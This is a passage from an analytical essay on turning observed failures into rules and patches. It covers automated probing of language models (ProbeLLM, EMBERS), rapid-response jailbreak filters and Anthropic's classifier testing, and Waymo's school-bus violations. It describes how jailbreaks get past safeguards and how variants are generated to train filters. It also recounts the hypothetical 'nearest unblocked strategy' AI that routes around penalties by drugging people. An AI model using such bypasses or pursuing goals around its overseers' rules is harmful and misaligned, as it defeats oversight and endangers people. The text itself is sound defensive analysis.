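Csurka and colleagues checked the chosen sentences less carefully than Johnson and colleagues checked the human ones. For the street scenes, they counted a photograph as matching a sentence only if two models that answer questions about images both classified it as a match. On one collection with human annotations, this procedure missed 62% of the true matches and wrongly accepted 9.5% of the images that did not match. They also scored the sentences on the same images the system had used to form its groups. Johnson and colleagues used their test set twice as well, but they confirmed every match by eye.

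A more recent method does use new images, though for a different purpose. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, a paper from May 2026, describe a way to choose which unlabelled images people should label first in order to find a model's failures. The system assigns each image the ten textual concepts that fit it best according to CLIP. For every concept, it calculates a *concept failure ratio* from the images on which the model was trained:

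concept failure ratio = misclassified training images with the concept / all training images with the concept

This is the precision of the rule "images with this concept fail". The system uses a simple statistical model to estimate how likely an image is to reveal a failure. The inputs are the ten ratios, the tested model's outputs, several measures of its uncertainty, and the image's distance from similar training images. The system needs the tested model's training data and hidden-layer activity, so black-box access is not enough.

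Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested the ranking on images they had not used to calculate the ratios. They scored it by dividing the number of distinct faults it found by the maximum possible for the number of images selected, where a fault is a cluster of similar failing images that presumably share a cause. On ImageNet, they selected 500 of 50,000 images, which could reveal at most 500 of the model's estimated 5,801 faults. The ranking scored 0.81, or about 405 faults, and the next best method, DeepGini, scored 0.76, or about 380. They report this as a 21% improvement because they divide the difference of 0.05 by the 0.24 between DeepGini's score and a perfect score. DeepGini uses only the model's output probabilities, so a tester with access to those could find nearly as many faults. On two smaller collections, the ranking scored 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the best alternative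 on each.

These scores show that the whole combination ranks new images well, but not that any particular concept predicts failure. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found from the weights in their statistical model that the concept ratios and the distance measure had the most influence, but many of the individual ratios could still be wrong. A test as strict as the one for the human descriptions would have people pick out the new images that contain a given concept, without seeing the model's results, and then compare the failure rate on those images with that concept's ratio.

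## Failure modes of language models found by automated probing

A language model can write as many new test questions as a tester can pay for, whereas a tester who wants more misclassified photographs has to find them. Until recently, researchers did most of the testing of language models by hand. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a study usually begins with a simple test that a model fails, followed by a larger evaluation to find out how general the failure is. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that automates both steps.

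They distinguish a *failure case*, a single question that the model answers wrongly, from a *failure mode*, a recurring pattern of wrong answers that share an error mechanism. For example, one mistake in a calculation with 32-bit numbers is a failure case, while regularly losing track of intermediate results in such calculations is a failure mode. A failure case is a violation, and the written description of a failure mode serves as a rule.

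### Dividing a fixed number of probes

Each probe is one new question for the tested model. A tester with a limited number of probes can look for unknown modes or collect more cases of a known one. Huang and colleagues combine the two aims in a utility formula:

U = min(n₁, m) + min(n₂, m) + … + min(n_K, m)

K is the number of modes found, n_k is the number of failures in mode k, and m is the largest number of failures that can count towards any one mode. Suppose that m is 10 and that two searches each find 40 failures:

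Search A, three modes: min(32, 10) + min(5, 10) + min(3, 10) = 10 + 5 + 3 = 18
Search B, five modes: 5 × min(8, 10) = 40

The cap means that 22 of search A's failures add nothing.

This utility is hard to maximise directly, and the number of modes is unknown until the system groups the failures at the end, so the system uses failure rates instead during the search. It builds two trees of questions, in which each new question branches off from an earlier one. In the *Macro* tree, it groups the questions asked so far, shows a question-writing model a typical question from each group, and has the model write one on a different topic. In the *Micro* tree, it keeps the topic and changes details such as names or attributes.

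Before each probe, the system gives both trees a score:

score = E/N + β √(ln T / N)

N is the number of probes the tree has received, E is how many of them failed, T is the total number of probes across both trees, and β determines how strongly the search favours the less-used tree. Suppose Macro has had 8 failures in 15 probes and Micro 2 in 5. With β = 1, Macro scores 0.53 + 0.45 = 0.98 and Micro scores 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17. Micro gets the next probe, despite its lower failure rate, because the system has tried it less. The system then uses the same kind of score to choose which earlier question to build on.

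The score does not reward finding a new failure mode. A branch that produces the same failure ten times scores as well as one that produces ten different failures, so variety depends on the instructions to the question writer.

### From wrong answers to a description

ProbeLLM uses only questions with definite answers. The question-writing model can run Python code and search the web to establish a reference answer. GPT-5.2 then judges whether the tested model's answer agrees with the reference answer.

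At the end of the search, the system turns the failures into descriptions in three steps:

1. GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the reference. The system then computes one embedding for the question and this description together. Using the question alone would tend to group failures by topic.
2. A clustering algorithm looks for dense groups of similar failures and leaves outliers ungrouped.
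3. For each group, a language model receives a few typical failures and several from the edge of the group. Each edge case comes with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The language model then writes a description of the failure mode.

The pairs in the last step are meant to show where the failures stop. The people who described groups of misclassified photographs had no such pairs, and many of their descriptions were too broad.

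### What the probes found

Huang and colleagues probed 12 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They took starting questions from five benchmarks on academic knowledge, language understanding, Python programming, common sense and popular misconceptions, and allowed 100 probes per benchmark. Between 31% and 90% of the generated questions produced wrong answers, depending on the model and benchmark. Ordinary users would see lower rates, because the search is designed to find questions the model gets wrong.

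For four models, Huang and colleagues compared the groups of failures from ProbeLLM with groups formed from the benchmarks' own questions.

| Model | Groups from ProbeLLM | Groups from benchmarks | Failures per group, ProbeLLM | Failures per group, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 4 | 12.6 | 60.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 18 | 6 | 10.6 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 2 | 13.6 | 114.0 |
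| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4 | 10.8 | 30.3 |

For Llama, ProbeLLM and the benchmarks each supplied about 240 grouped failures, but ProbeLLM's formed 19 groups and the benchmarks' only four. Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM finds more varied and more specific failure modes. Another possible explanation is that Micro search produces many versions of the same question, which form small, dense groups.

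In a second comparison, Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and grouped them again. Few groups contained failures from both, which they interpret as evidence of new failure modes. But questions written by the same model may also share a style, which could cause them to be grouped separately from the benchmark questions.

The number of modes also depends on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 had ten modes when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them, ten when Llama 3.3 70B did, and five in another experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash had six with Claude as the writer and 11 with Llama. Developers who report how many failure modes a model has would therefore also need to report how they set up the search.

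The algorithm needs several similar failures to identify a mode, so a model that fails less often in a fixed number of probes will tend to have fewer modes even if its failures are just as varied. Across the 12 models, the correlation between error rate and number of modes was 0.864. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, the error rate fell from 75% to 29% and the number of modes from 16 to five. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models have eliminated whole categories of error, but the number of modes could also have fallen because there were fewer failures to group.

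Many failures did not fit into any mode. Huang and colleagues report this share for five models, and it ranged from 31.7% to 50.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 293 of its 500 questions wrongly, but its 11 modes contain only about 149 of those failures. Even accurate descriptions of all 11 modes would therefore leave out about half of the failures the search found.

### Nobody tested new questions written from the descriptions

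A useful description should let a tester write new questions and predict roughly how often the model will fail on them. Huang and colleagues did not test whether their descriptions make this possible, and the descriptions do not include predicted failure rates.

Five annotators, all computer science students, compared descriptions with several failures from the corresponding groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, the descriptions scored 4.27 for faithfulness to the failures, 4.37 for specificity and 4.47 for usefulness. In another test, the annotators saw four failures from one group and one from a different group, and identified the odd one out 93.3% of the time. The groups therefore seem coherent, but the work on photographs showed that a description can fit a coherent group of failures well and still predict new ones poorly.

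Micro search does try new questions, but it does so before the description exists, and each question is a variation on an earlier one. Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for this step. Suppose that every close variation of a failing question fails with a probability of at least p. Then n independent variations will produce at least one more failure with a probability of at least

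1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Huang and colleagues treat one further failure among the variations of a failed question as confirmation of a failure mode. But if a model fails on 30% of all generated questions, as GPT-5.2 nearly did, five unrelated questions would also produce at least one failure 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). To show a pattern, the model would have to fail more often on the variations than on other questions.

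To test the description directly, the tester could give it to a question writer who had not seen the original failures and ask for 100 questions that match it and 100 on the same subject that do not. If the model failed much more often on the matching questions, the description would have some predictive value.

*TRUE* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It uses a language model to compare wrong solutions with correct ones and describe possible failure modes. It then adds a described difficulty to problems the tested model had solved and removes it from problems the model had failed. If the results change, that is some evidence that the difficulty matters, at least for those problems.

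Other researchers evaluate the search for failures more than the rules it produces. For example, *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) evaluates methods by how often their questions cause failures and how varied those failures are. A method could do well on both measures and still produce descriptions with no predictive value.

To patch two models, Huang and colleagues trained them on a mix of questions they had answered wrongly and questions they had answered correctly. Performance improved on difficult questions that ProbeLLM had found and stayed stable on ordinary benchmark questions. The gains levelled off after 150–200 training examples. The training used the questions rather than the descriptions, so the gains are not evidence that the descriptions are correct.

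### Where a description stops applying

One of ProbeLLM's published descriptions, "Constraint Drift in Relational Schema Design", covers two mistakes the model makes when asked to design a database. The model stores an author's name in the table of books even though it has created a separate table of authors, so the two could become inconsistent if the name changes. It also writes validity checks that look up data in other tables, which standard SQL, the usual database language, does not allow.

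Most of this description is about the model's answer. Huang and colleagues define a failure mode by how the model fails, which helps a developer understand the error but makes the description hard to use as a rule. Before the model responds, nobody can tell whether a question will lead to "constraint drift". If a case matches only when the answer contains the described mistakes, every match is a failure and the precision is 100% by definition.

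To make predictions, a tester therefore has to extract a condition on the question, perhaps "asks for a database design that avoids redundancy". Readers could still disagree about whether this includes a request to correct an existing design, or one for a database with a single table. Each interpretation would produce different test questions and probably a different failure rate. A trained filter would at least apply the same criterion to every question.

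The rules that Gao and colleagues learned for question-answering systems have clearer boundaries. According to one rule, RoBERTa tends to fail, with an error rate of 70%, when the answer contains the name of an American state. A program can check this condition, so two testers would select the same questions. But no predefined feature corresponds to the condition "requires the model to keep several design principles in mind".

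The boundary also depends on what counts as one failure mode. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts two incidents in the same mode if the same concrete mitigation would detect or prevent both. By this definition, the database example probably contains two modes, because running the design in ordinary database software would expose the invalid checks but not the redundant column. This definition may be more useful to a developer planning repairs, although it requires some idea of what the repairs would be.

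The description also attributes the mistakes to copying familiar templates without checking the design principles. This explanation may be true, but a language model guessed it from a handful of examples. To test it, someone would have to compare requests that resemble common templates with equally difficult requests that do not.

### From observed defects to new tests in research agents

In *EMBERS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used observed failures to create new tests, then measured how often those tests failed. They studied *deep research systems*, in which a language model breaks a difficult question into subquestions, searches the web over many rounds and combines what it finds into an answer.

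Li and colleagues collected 1,932 runs from three such systems and examined 384 incorrect ones by hand, looking in each for the earliest error that the system had failed to correct. In 65.6% of these incorrect runs, that error occurred when the system formed subquestions; in 24.2%, when it searched; and in 10.2%, in its final reasoning. For example, a system that needed to know when a film's story takes place shortened "story setting time" to "story time" in its search, which could lead it to the release date instead. Because they cover only incorrect runs, these percentages don't measure how likely each stage is to fail. Li and colleagues also did not correct the errors and resume the runs, so they could not confirm that the errors had caused the wrong answers.

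Li and colleagues sorted the errors into nine kinds of defect and turned eight of them into nine ways of altering a question or search. They left out the ninth defect, unreadable web pages, because it is a problem with the websites and browsing tools. Five of the alterations change only the user's question, so a tester with black-box access could use them. The other four change a search partway through a run and then let the system continue, which requires control over its intermediate steps. They could not test DeepDiver, one of the original three systems, because they lacked this control.

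Each test begins with a question that the system has answered correctly three times in a row. DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, alters the question or search and uses web searches to check that the right answer should stay the same. If the system then answers wrongly, the test counts as a failure. The table shows results for four of the alterations.

| Observed defect | Share of the 384 failures | Alteration in the new tests | Tests that failed |
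|---|---|---|---|
| Loses necessary context | 18.5% | Make important qualifiers less explicit | 65.95% |
| Cannot identify something from an indirect description | 10.9% | Replace a name with an indirect description | 55.14% |
| Fails at a simple operation after long research | 10.2% | Add a counting, ordering or arithmetic step | 35.39% |
| Search is sensitive to its wording | 5.7% | Add irrelevant words to the search | 20.84% |

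All nine alterations led to failures. Li and colleagues tested two systems with two language models each, on four collections of questions, and found 8,340 failing tests in total. In the only setting where they report failures by original question, 89 of the 90 questions had at least one altered version that failed.

EMBERS found 7.87 times as many failures as RobustAlpacaEval, an existing method that paraphrases questions, partly because it ran 4.45 times as many tests in the same 24 hours. It also found about 1.8 times as many failures per test, which suggests that the defects are a better guide to new failures than general paraphrasing. EMBERS found almost the same number of failures per test as DR-Arena, which writes new research tasks from live web pages. However, human reviewers found that only 28% of a sample of DR-Arena's tests kept the purpose of the original question, so many of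 its failures may result from comparing answers with the wrong reference.

Some of EMBERS's tests had similar faults. In a sample of 384, 93.5% kept the original purpose and 88.8% kept all the information needed to determine the answer. Among the faulty tests that Li and colleagues examined more closely, 63.2% had lost information that identified the right answer. In one, the alteration that makes qualifiers less explicit had replaced the year and score in a question about the Eurovision Song Contest with vague phrases, so nobody could have known which countries it referred to. This alteration also had the highest failure rate, and some of those failures may have been caused by faulty tests. The paper does not give the share of faulty tests for each alteration.

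Chance may explain part of the lowest rate, 20.84%, because Li and colleagues ran each altered test only once. If a system answers a question correctly 85% of the time, it has a 61% chance of passing the three initial runs, but it would still fail a fourth run of the unchanged question 15% of the time. Running the original questions again alongside the altered ones would show how much of the 20.84% came from the irrelevant words.

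Li and colleagues also trained one of the language models on runs that EMBERS generated. The share of questions the model answered correctly in all three attempts rose from 48.5% to 54.5% on one benchmark and from 60.4% to 69.6% on another. They did not check whether the alterations still caused as many failures after this training.

### When a language model is the judge

In ProbeLLM's main experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, judged the answers and described the errors. In EMBERS, DeepSeek-V3.2 altered the questions and judged the answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using one model for both tasks could introduce related errors. For example, a model that misunderstands a question when writing the test may misunderstand it in the same way when judging the answer.

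In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), automatic checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidate tests written by a language model, or about 21%. But a language model also performed some of these checks, so the tests that passed could still contain errors.

Huang and colleagues' annotators agreed with every judge verdict they reviewed, although the paper does not report how many they reviewed. The people who checked EMBERS agreed with 88% of its judge's verdicts. Judging was probably harder for EMBERS, because research systems give long answers with explanations and citations. About half of the mistakes were false failures and half were missed failures. If failing and passing tests were equally common in the sample, about 12% of the 8,340 reported failures, or about 1,000, were false.

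A wrong reference answer can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict, even when it compares the two answers correctly. Huang and colleagues' annotators confirmed only 93.6% of the reference answers. If the other 6.4% were all wrong and always led to reported failures, they would account for about 22% of the failures of a model with a 29% error rate, such as GPT-5.2, but only 8% for a model with an 80% error rate. Faulty tests can therefore make up a larger share of apparent failures as models improve, and a description based on a small group of failures could describe mistakes in the tests.

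A second language model may not be a reliable substitute for human reviewers. Li and colleagues had GPT-6 repeat the human review of all three methods' tests. For EMBERS, people found that 88.8% of the tests kept the necessary information, close to GPT-6's figure of 90.6%. But for DR-Arena, which had many more faulty tests, the human figure was 65.9% and GPT-6's was 32.8%.

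## Training a filter on a few observed jailbreaks

Developers use trained filters against *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a language model to give harmful answers that its developer trained it to refuse. Here the harmful answer is the violation, and the filter is both the rule and the patch. A filter gives a definite answer for every request, unlike a written description of a failure mode, but nobody can tell from inspecting it what condition it applies.

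*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer could build such a filter after seeing only a few jailbreaks. Because attackers had broken some of the strongest defences within hours of release, Peng and colleagues proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each kind that appears, rather than seek a defence that would withstand everything. The models and attacks in their tests are now old, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since tried the method on attacks against its own filters.

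### From one jailbreak to a thousand

The strongest version of the method has four steps:

1. Observe a successful jailbreak.
2. Have a language model summarise the jailbreak's strategy and write new prompts that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues call this *jailbreak proliferation* and produced 1,000 variants for each family of attacks.
3. Retrain an existing filter on the observed jailbreaks, the variants and an equal number of harmless requests.
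4. Adjust the filter's threshold so that it refuses as many of the harmless training requests as it did before.

The filter reads only the user's prompt, so building it doesn't require access to the internals of the model it protects.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on six published families of attacks, running each against three non-overlapping sets of 100 harmful requests. The examples that the defender could observe came from successful attacks on the first set. The second set tested the same form of each attack on new requests, and the third tested an altered form that the defender had not seen. A separate language model, serving as the oracle, judged whether each answer was harmful. The tests compared five defences, all using the same variants, on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

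| Defence | How it uses the jailbreaks and variants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning | Retrains the filter on them | Largest reduction in successful attacks, both familiar and altered |
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that match them | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical representations of prompts | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
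| Guard Few-shot | Shows the filter the five most similar ones alongside each new prompt | Lost less on altered attacks than Regex or Embedding |
| Defense Prompt | Adds text to the user's prompt to counteract the attack | Sometimes did better on altered attacks than on familiar ones |

Of these, only Regex produces rules a person could read, much like the replacement rules for reworded questions. It was weak on altered attacks, but Embedding, which produces no readable rules, had the same weakness, so the result doesn't show that readable rules generalise worse.

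Retraining the filter on one observed jailbreak per family reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of altered attacks by 93.6%. Both reductions are relative to the success rate before retraining, so they describe the share of previously successful attacks that the new filter stops. The first estimates recall within a family, and the second estimates recall slightly beyond what the defender saw. About 6.4% of the altered attacks that used to work still got through, 16 times the share of familiar ones (0.4%). Most of the defences improved further when they had more than one example of each family.

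The altered attacks still belonged to families the defender had observed. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers put every example of one type of jailbreak into the test set and train the detector on the other types. This would measure recall on a type the detector had never seen, which the 93.6% does not.

All five defences also blocked more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT, and found that retraining the filter increased it only minimally. But they acknowledge that the filter may have partly adapted to WildChat, because the harmless requests used in training came from there too. WildChat's requests had also passed through moderation software, so probably few of them resembled harmful ones. A harmless request that does, such as a biology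 student's question about viruses, would be a harder test of the filter's precision than a request for a recipe.

### The variant writer decides what counts as similar

Adding 1,000 variants per family cut the success rate of attacks against the retrained filter from 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over familiar and altered attacks. Peng and colleagues repeated the observed jailbreaks in the training set without variants to make both sets the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples and not their number. The variants also roughly halved the success rate of attacks against Regex and Embedding, but they hardly helped Defense Prompt.

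A single jailbreak, like the single crash of the square-root calculator, is consistent with many rules. The filter could learn to block that exact prompt, every prompt on the same subject, or every prompt with the same structure. The variants steer the filter towards the last rule, because the writer was told to keep the strategy and structure and change the harmful request. The test on familiar attacks made the same kind of change. The altered attacks also changed the technique, which the variants were supposed to preserve, so it isn't surprising that more of them got through.

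The filter therefore learns to catch what the variant-writing model treats as similar to the observed jailbreaks. If that model misidentifies what made a jailbreak work, all 1,000 variants may reflect that error. Replacing the weakest variant-writing model with the strongest reduced successful attacks on the retrained filter by about 40%, although more capable models did not do better in every case.

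Some variants also failed to ask for anything harmful. In one published example, the writer was supposed to request bomb instructions but instead requested a device that could warn a community of an emergency. The training sets contained about 1,000 variants per family, as many as the writer produced, so Peng and colleagues apparently did not remove such mistakes. A filter that learns from them may block ordinary requests for help with emergency planning. Alhazen avoids this problem by running every new input. For jailbreaks, a developer could run each variant on an unfiltered model and keep only those that produce harmful answers, though this would require many more model runs.

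### Violations that move when a patch blocks them

Attackers can see when a filter has blocked them and try something else, whereas the calculator crashes on the same 31 inputs no matter how many of them a tester finds. The filter's recall on past attacks may therefore poorly predict its recall on future ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) notes that new jailbreaks often differ substantially from existing ones, which makes detectors less accurate, and proposes retraining detectors continuously. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer produces its patches might design attacks to exploit that process. Violations can also continue after a patch when nobody is trying to get around it. For example, Waymo's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after a software recall.

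Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a similar problem in which the AI itself searches for ways around the rules. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it finds that it could do this by giving them heroin. Its programmers notice the plan and penalise giving heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise a list of drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. After they forbid it to administer any drug, it plans to pay people to administer drugs instead, and later to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

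If U_i is the AI's measure of how good an outcome is in round i, each patch adds a penalty P_i:

U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i

P_i is negative for the outcomes that the programmers have excluded and zero for all others. Suppose the AI rates heroin at 90, cocaine at 88 and telling jokes at 10. A penalty of −100 on heroin lowers its score to −10, which makes cocaine the best option. A penalty of −1,000,000 would have the same effect, because cocaine would still score 88. The AI would tell jokes only if the penalty covered every harmful option scoring above 10. Even then, the patch might only seem to work until the AI became capable enough to think of another harmful option.

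The argument depends on three conditions. The system must search for the option that best meets some criterion, so that when one option is blocked, a similar one may meet the criterion almost as well. There must be too many such options for the designers to list, unlike the nine squares of noughts and crosses. The designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. A chess program doesn't need endless patches of this kind because its designers can define checkmate.

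Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a system that maximises an explicit goal, with special penalties for bad solutions, looks "totally doomed" for many reasons. He expected that reasonable people would mostly not try to build one, so he saw the problem as an argument against that design rather than an obstacle for every developer. Yudkowsky suspected that advanced AI systems would end up maximising something over a wide range of options even if their designers had intended otherwise.

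The same conditions apply to people who write jailbreaks, with no need to assume anything about how future AI will work. They search for prompts that produce a harmful answer, and nobody can list all the prompts they might try. But while cocaine scored almost as well as heroin, a jailbreaker's next-best option may be much worse than the one the filter blocked. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model answered questions under two attacks of the kinds that had evaded Anthropic's earlier filters. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A patch can therefore make jailbreaks less useful even if it doesn't end them. Because the two attacks differed so much, Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers could probably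 find others that preserve more of the model's ability.

### How filters have held up since 2025

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of rapid response on attacks by human testers. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts by date, produced variants of the earlier half, and trained a filter on them. On the later half, the attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, a reduction of about 95%, close to the 93.6% that Peng and colleagues found for altered attacks. Anthropic also reports that false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced biology questions, which are near the subject of the filter.

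Splitting the data by date is more realistic than altering known attacks by hand, because the later prompts include attacks the testers thought of afterwards. But the testers were attacking the old filters. They could not see which prompts the new filter would block and adjust them, so the test does not measure how well the filter works once attackers adapt to it.

Speed may matter as much as recall. Creating the new filter took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although Anthropic says deploying it could take days. In a public challenge to get past earlier filters for questions about chemical weapons, 339 people succeeded on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, each needing an estimated 33 hours or more. If finding a new jailbreak takes days and blocking it takes hours, the developer can keep up, but only with jailbreaks it knows about. It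 can't produce variants of one that an attacker keeps secret. Peng and colleagues also caution that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could cause substantial damage.

Anthropic's main filters get their generality from written rules rather than from observed jailbreaks. They follow the method of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which the developer writes rules about which content to allow and block, and language models turn these rules into training examples. Attackers still found ways around these filters. Cunningham and colleagues identified two families of attack, reconstruction and output obfuscation, and redesigned the system in response. The earlier system checked requests and answers with separate filters, whereas the new filter checks each answer together with the request that led to it.

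More training examples alone could not have given the old answer filter the information it lacked. Similarly, the object detector's scene rules could not refer to pedestrians at the T-junction.

Human testers then attacked four versions of the system. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it made the system answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unfiltered model's answers.

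| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Same, with a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The counts are small. At the earlier filters' rate, testers would find an average of about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The result also depends on who is searching. No tester in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got the version with a low-compute first check to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

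Even with these low refusal rates, precision could be low if attacks are rare. If one request in 100,000 were an attack and the final version caught it, that version would refuse about 50 requests, 49 of them harmless, for a precision of 2%.

### One reported bypass and a wider filter

In June 2026, a single report led Anthropic to train a new filter for Claude Fable 5, which was already in public use. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique,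 and Anthropic gave no figures for related techniques or for the additional false alarms.

The seriousness of the violation was also debatable. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and described the behaviour as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another jailbreak claim, made shortly after the model's launch, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak. Developers who decide what counts as a jailbreak also influence how many their filters appear to miss.

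Fable 5's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a *safety margin*, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter may then reach only requests that would have done little damage. This resembles Arbital's recommendation that an AI should choose from approved options instead of from everything its designers haven't forbidden. Anthropic went further for biology and launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked.

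Anthropic later recovered some of the lost precision by rewriting the filter's rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company defined harmless uses in more detail, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic says it still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for harm, but the company published no recall figures from before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether recall fell as precision rose.

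## Waymo's school-bus violations and the software recall

Anthropic can run a new filter on thousands of recorded prompts before anyone depends on it, but a school district can't find out whether robotaxis will stop for its buses until one meets a bus. The district in Austin, Texas, has been in this position since 2025 with Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed such buses, and the rule Waymo derived from these violations turned out to cover only some of them.

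### From one video to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. It knew of one incident at the time, but NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concludes that similar earlier incidents were very likely.

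The Austin Independent School District then reviewed camera recordings from its buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the bus drivers had reported nothing, but the recordings showed repeated violations. By 20 November, the district had counted 19, all between 19 August and 14 November.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes what the company thought caused these violations. The software is designed to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. While a car was stopped or stopping for a school bus, the new software could calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved out of the way, even though the bus still had its lights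 flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first event it knows of with this cause was also on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. It is unclear from the report whether this was the Atlanta incident. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It attributed 12 citations to the cause, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

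The report doesn't specify whether a neural network makes the predictions that changed. Waymo told the Austin television station KXAN that it uses advanced machine-learning models to prepare its cars to detect and respond to situations, but this doesn't identify the faulty component either. Either way, the school district couldn't see how the software worked internally.

### The violation, the cause and the patch

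The official documents contain three different conditions, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| | Condition | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | The car passes a stopped school bus that has its lights flashing or its stop arm out | Anyone with a camera at the scene |
| Cause given by Waymo | The car is yielding to the bus, the software calculates that the car is in the way, and the car drives on | Waymo, using the car's logs |
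| Patch | The software no longer ranks getting out of the way above waiting for a bus with active signals | Waymo, by running the software |

The district can use the description of the violation to count violations, but not to predict when the next one will happen. Knowing the cause makes prediction possible, at least for someone who can see the software's calculations. The patch removes that cause, so it would stop every violation if they all had the same cause.

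The district's list suggests that the violations did not all have the same cause. Waymo attributed 12 citations to one cause. Even if all 12 came from Austin, that cause would explain only 12 of the 19 violations there, so its recall, in the statistical sense, is at most 63% on the district's list. The district also started counting on 19 August, about four weeks before Waymo deployed the new release widely, and any violations in those weeks probably had another cause.

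NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* includes KXAN's description of the videos. Some cars stopped briefly and then drove around the bus, as we would expect from Waymo's explanation. Others passed the first stop arm, stopped abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second arm, and some did not stop at all. Waymo also gave KXAN a different account of the Atlanta incident, saying that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible.

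In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues that Waymo's explanation does not match the videos. Many of the cars did not visibly slow down, and those that stopped and went on were generally not making room for the bus. The second point is weaker, because Waymo claims only that the software calculated that the car was in the way, and a wrong calculation could make a car drive on when it was blocking nobody. But the explanation assumes that the car was already yielding, so it fits badly with the cars that did not visibly slow down.

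Koopman also speculates that a major change to *end-to-end* machine learning, in which one trained system performs most of the processing that turns sensor data into driving, caused the trouble. The recall report mentions only a change in how the software predicts other road users' behaviour, so it neither confirms nor excludes this explanation.

### What happened on 12 January 2026

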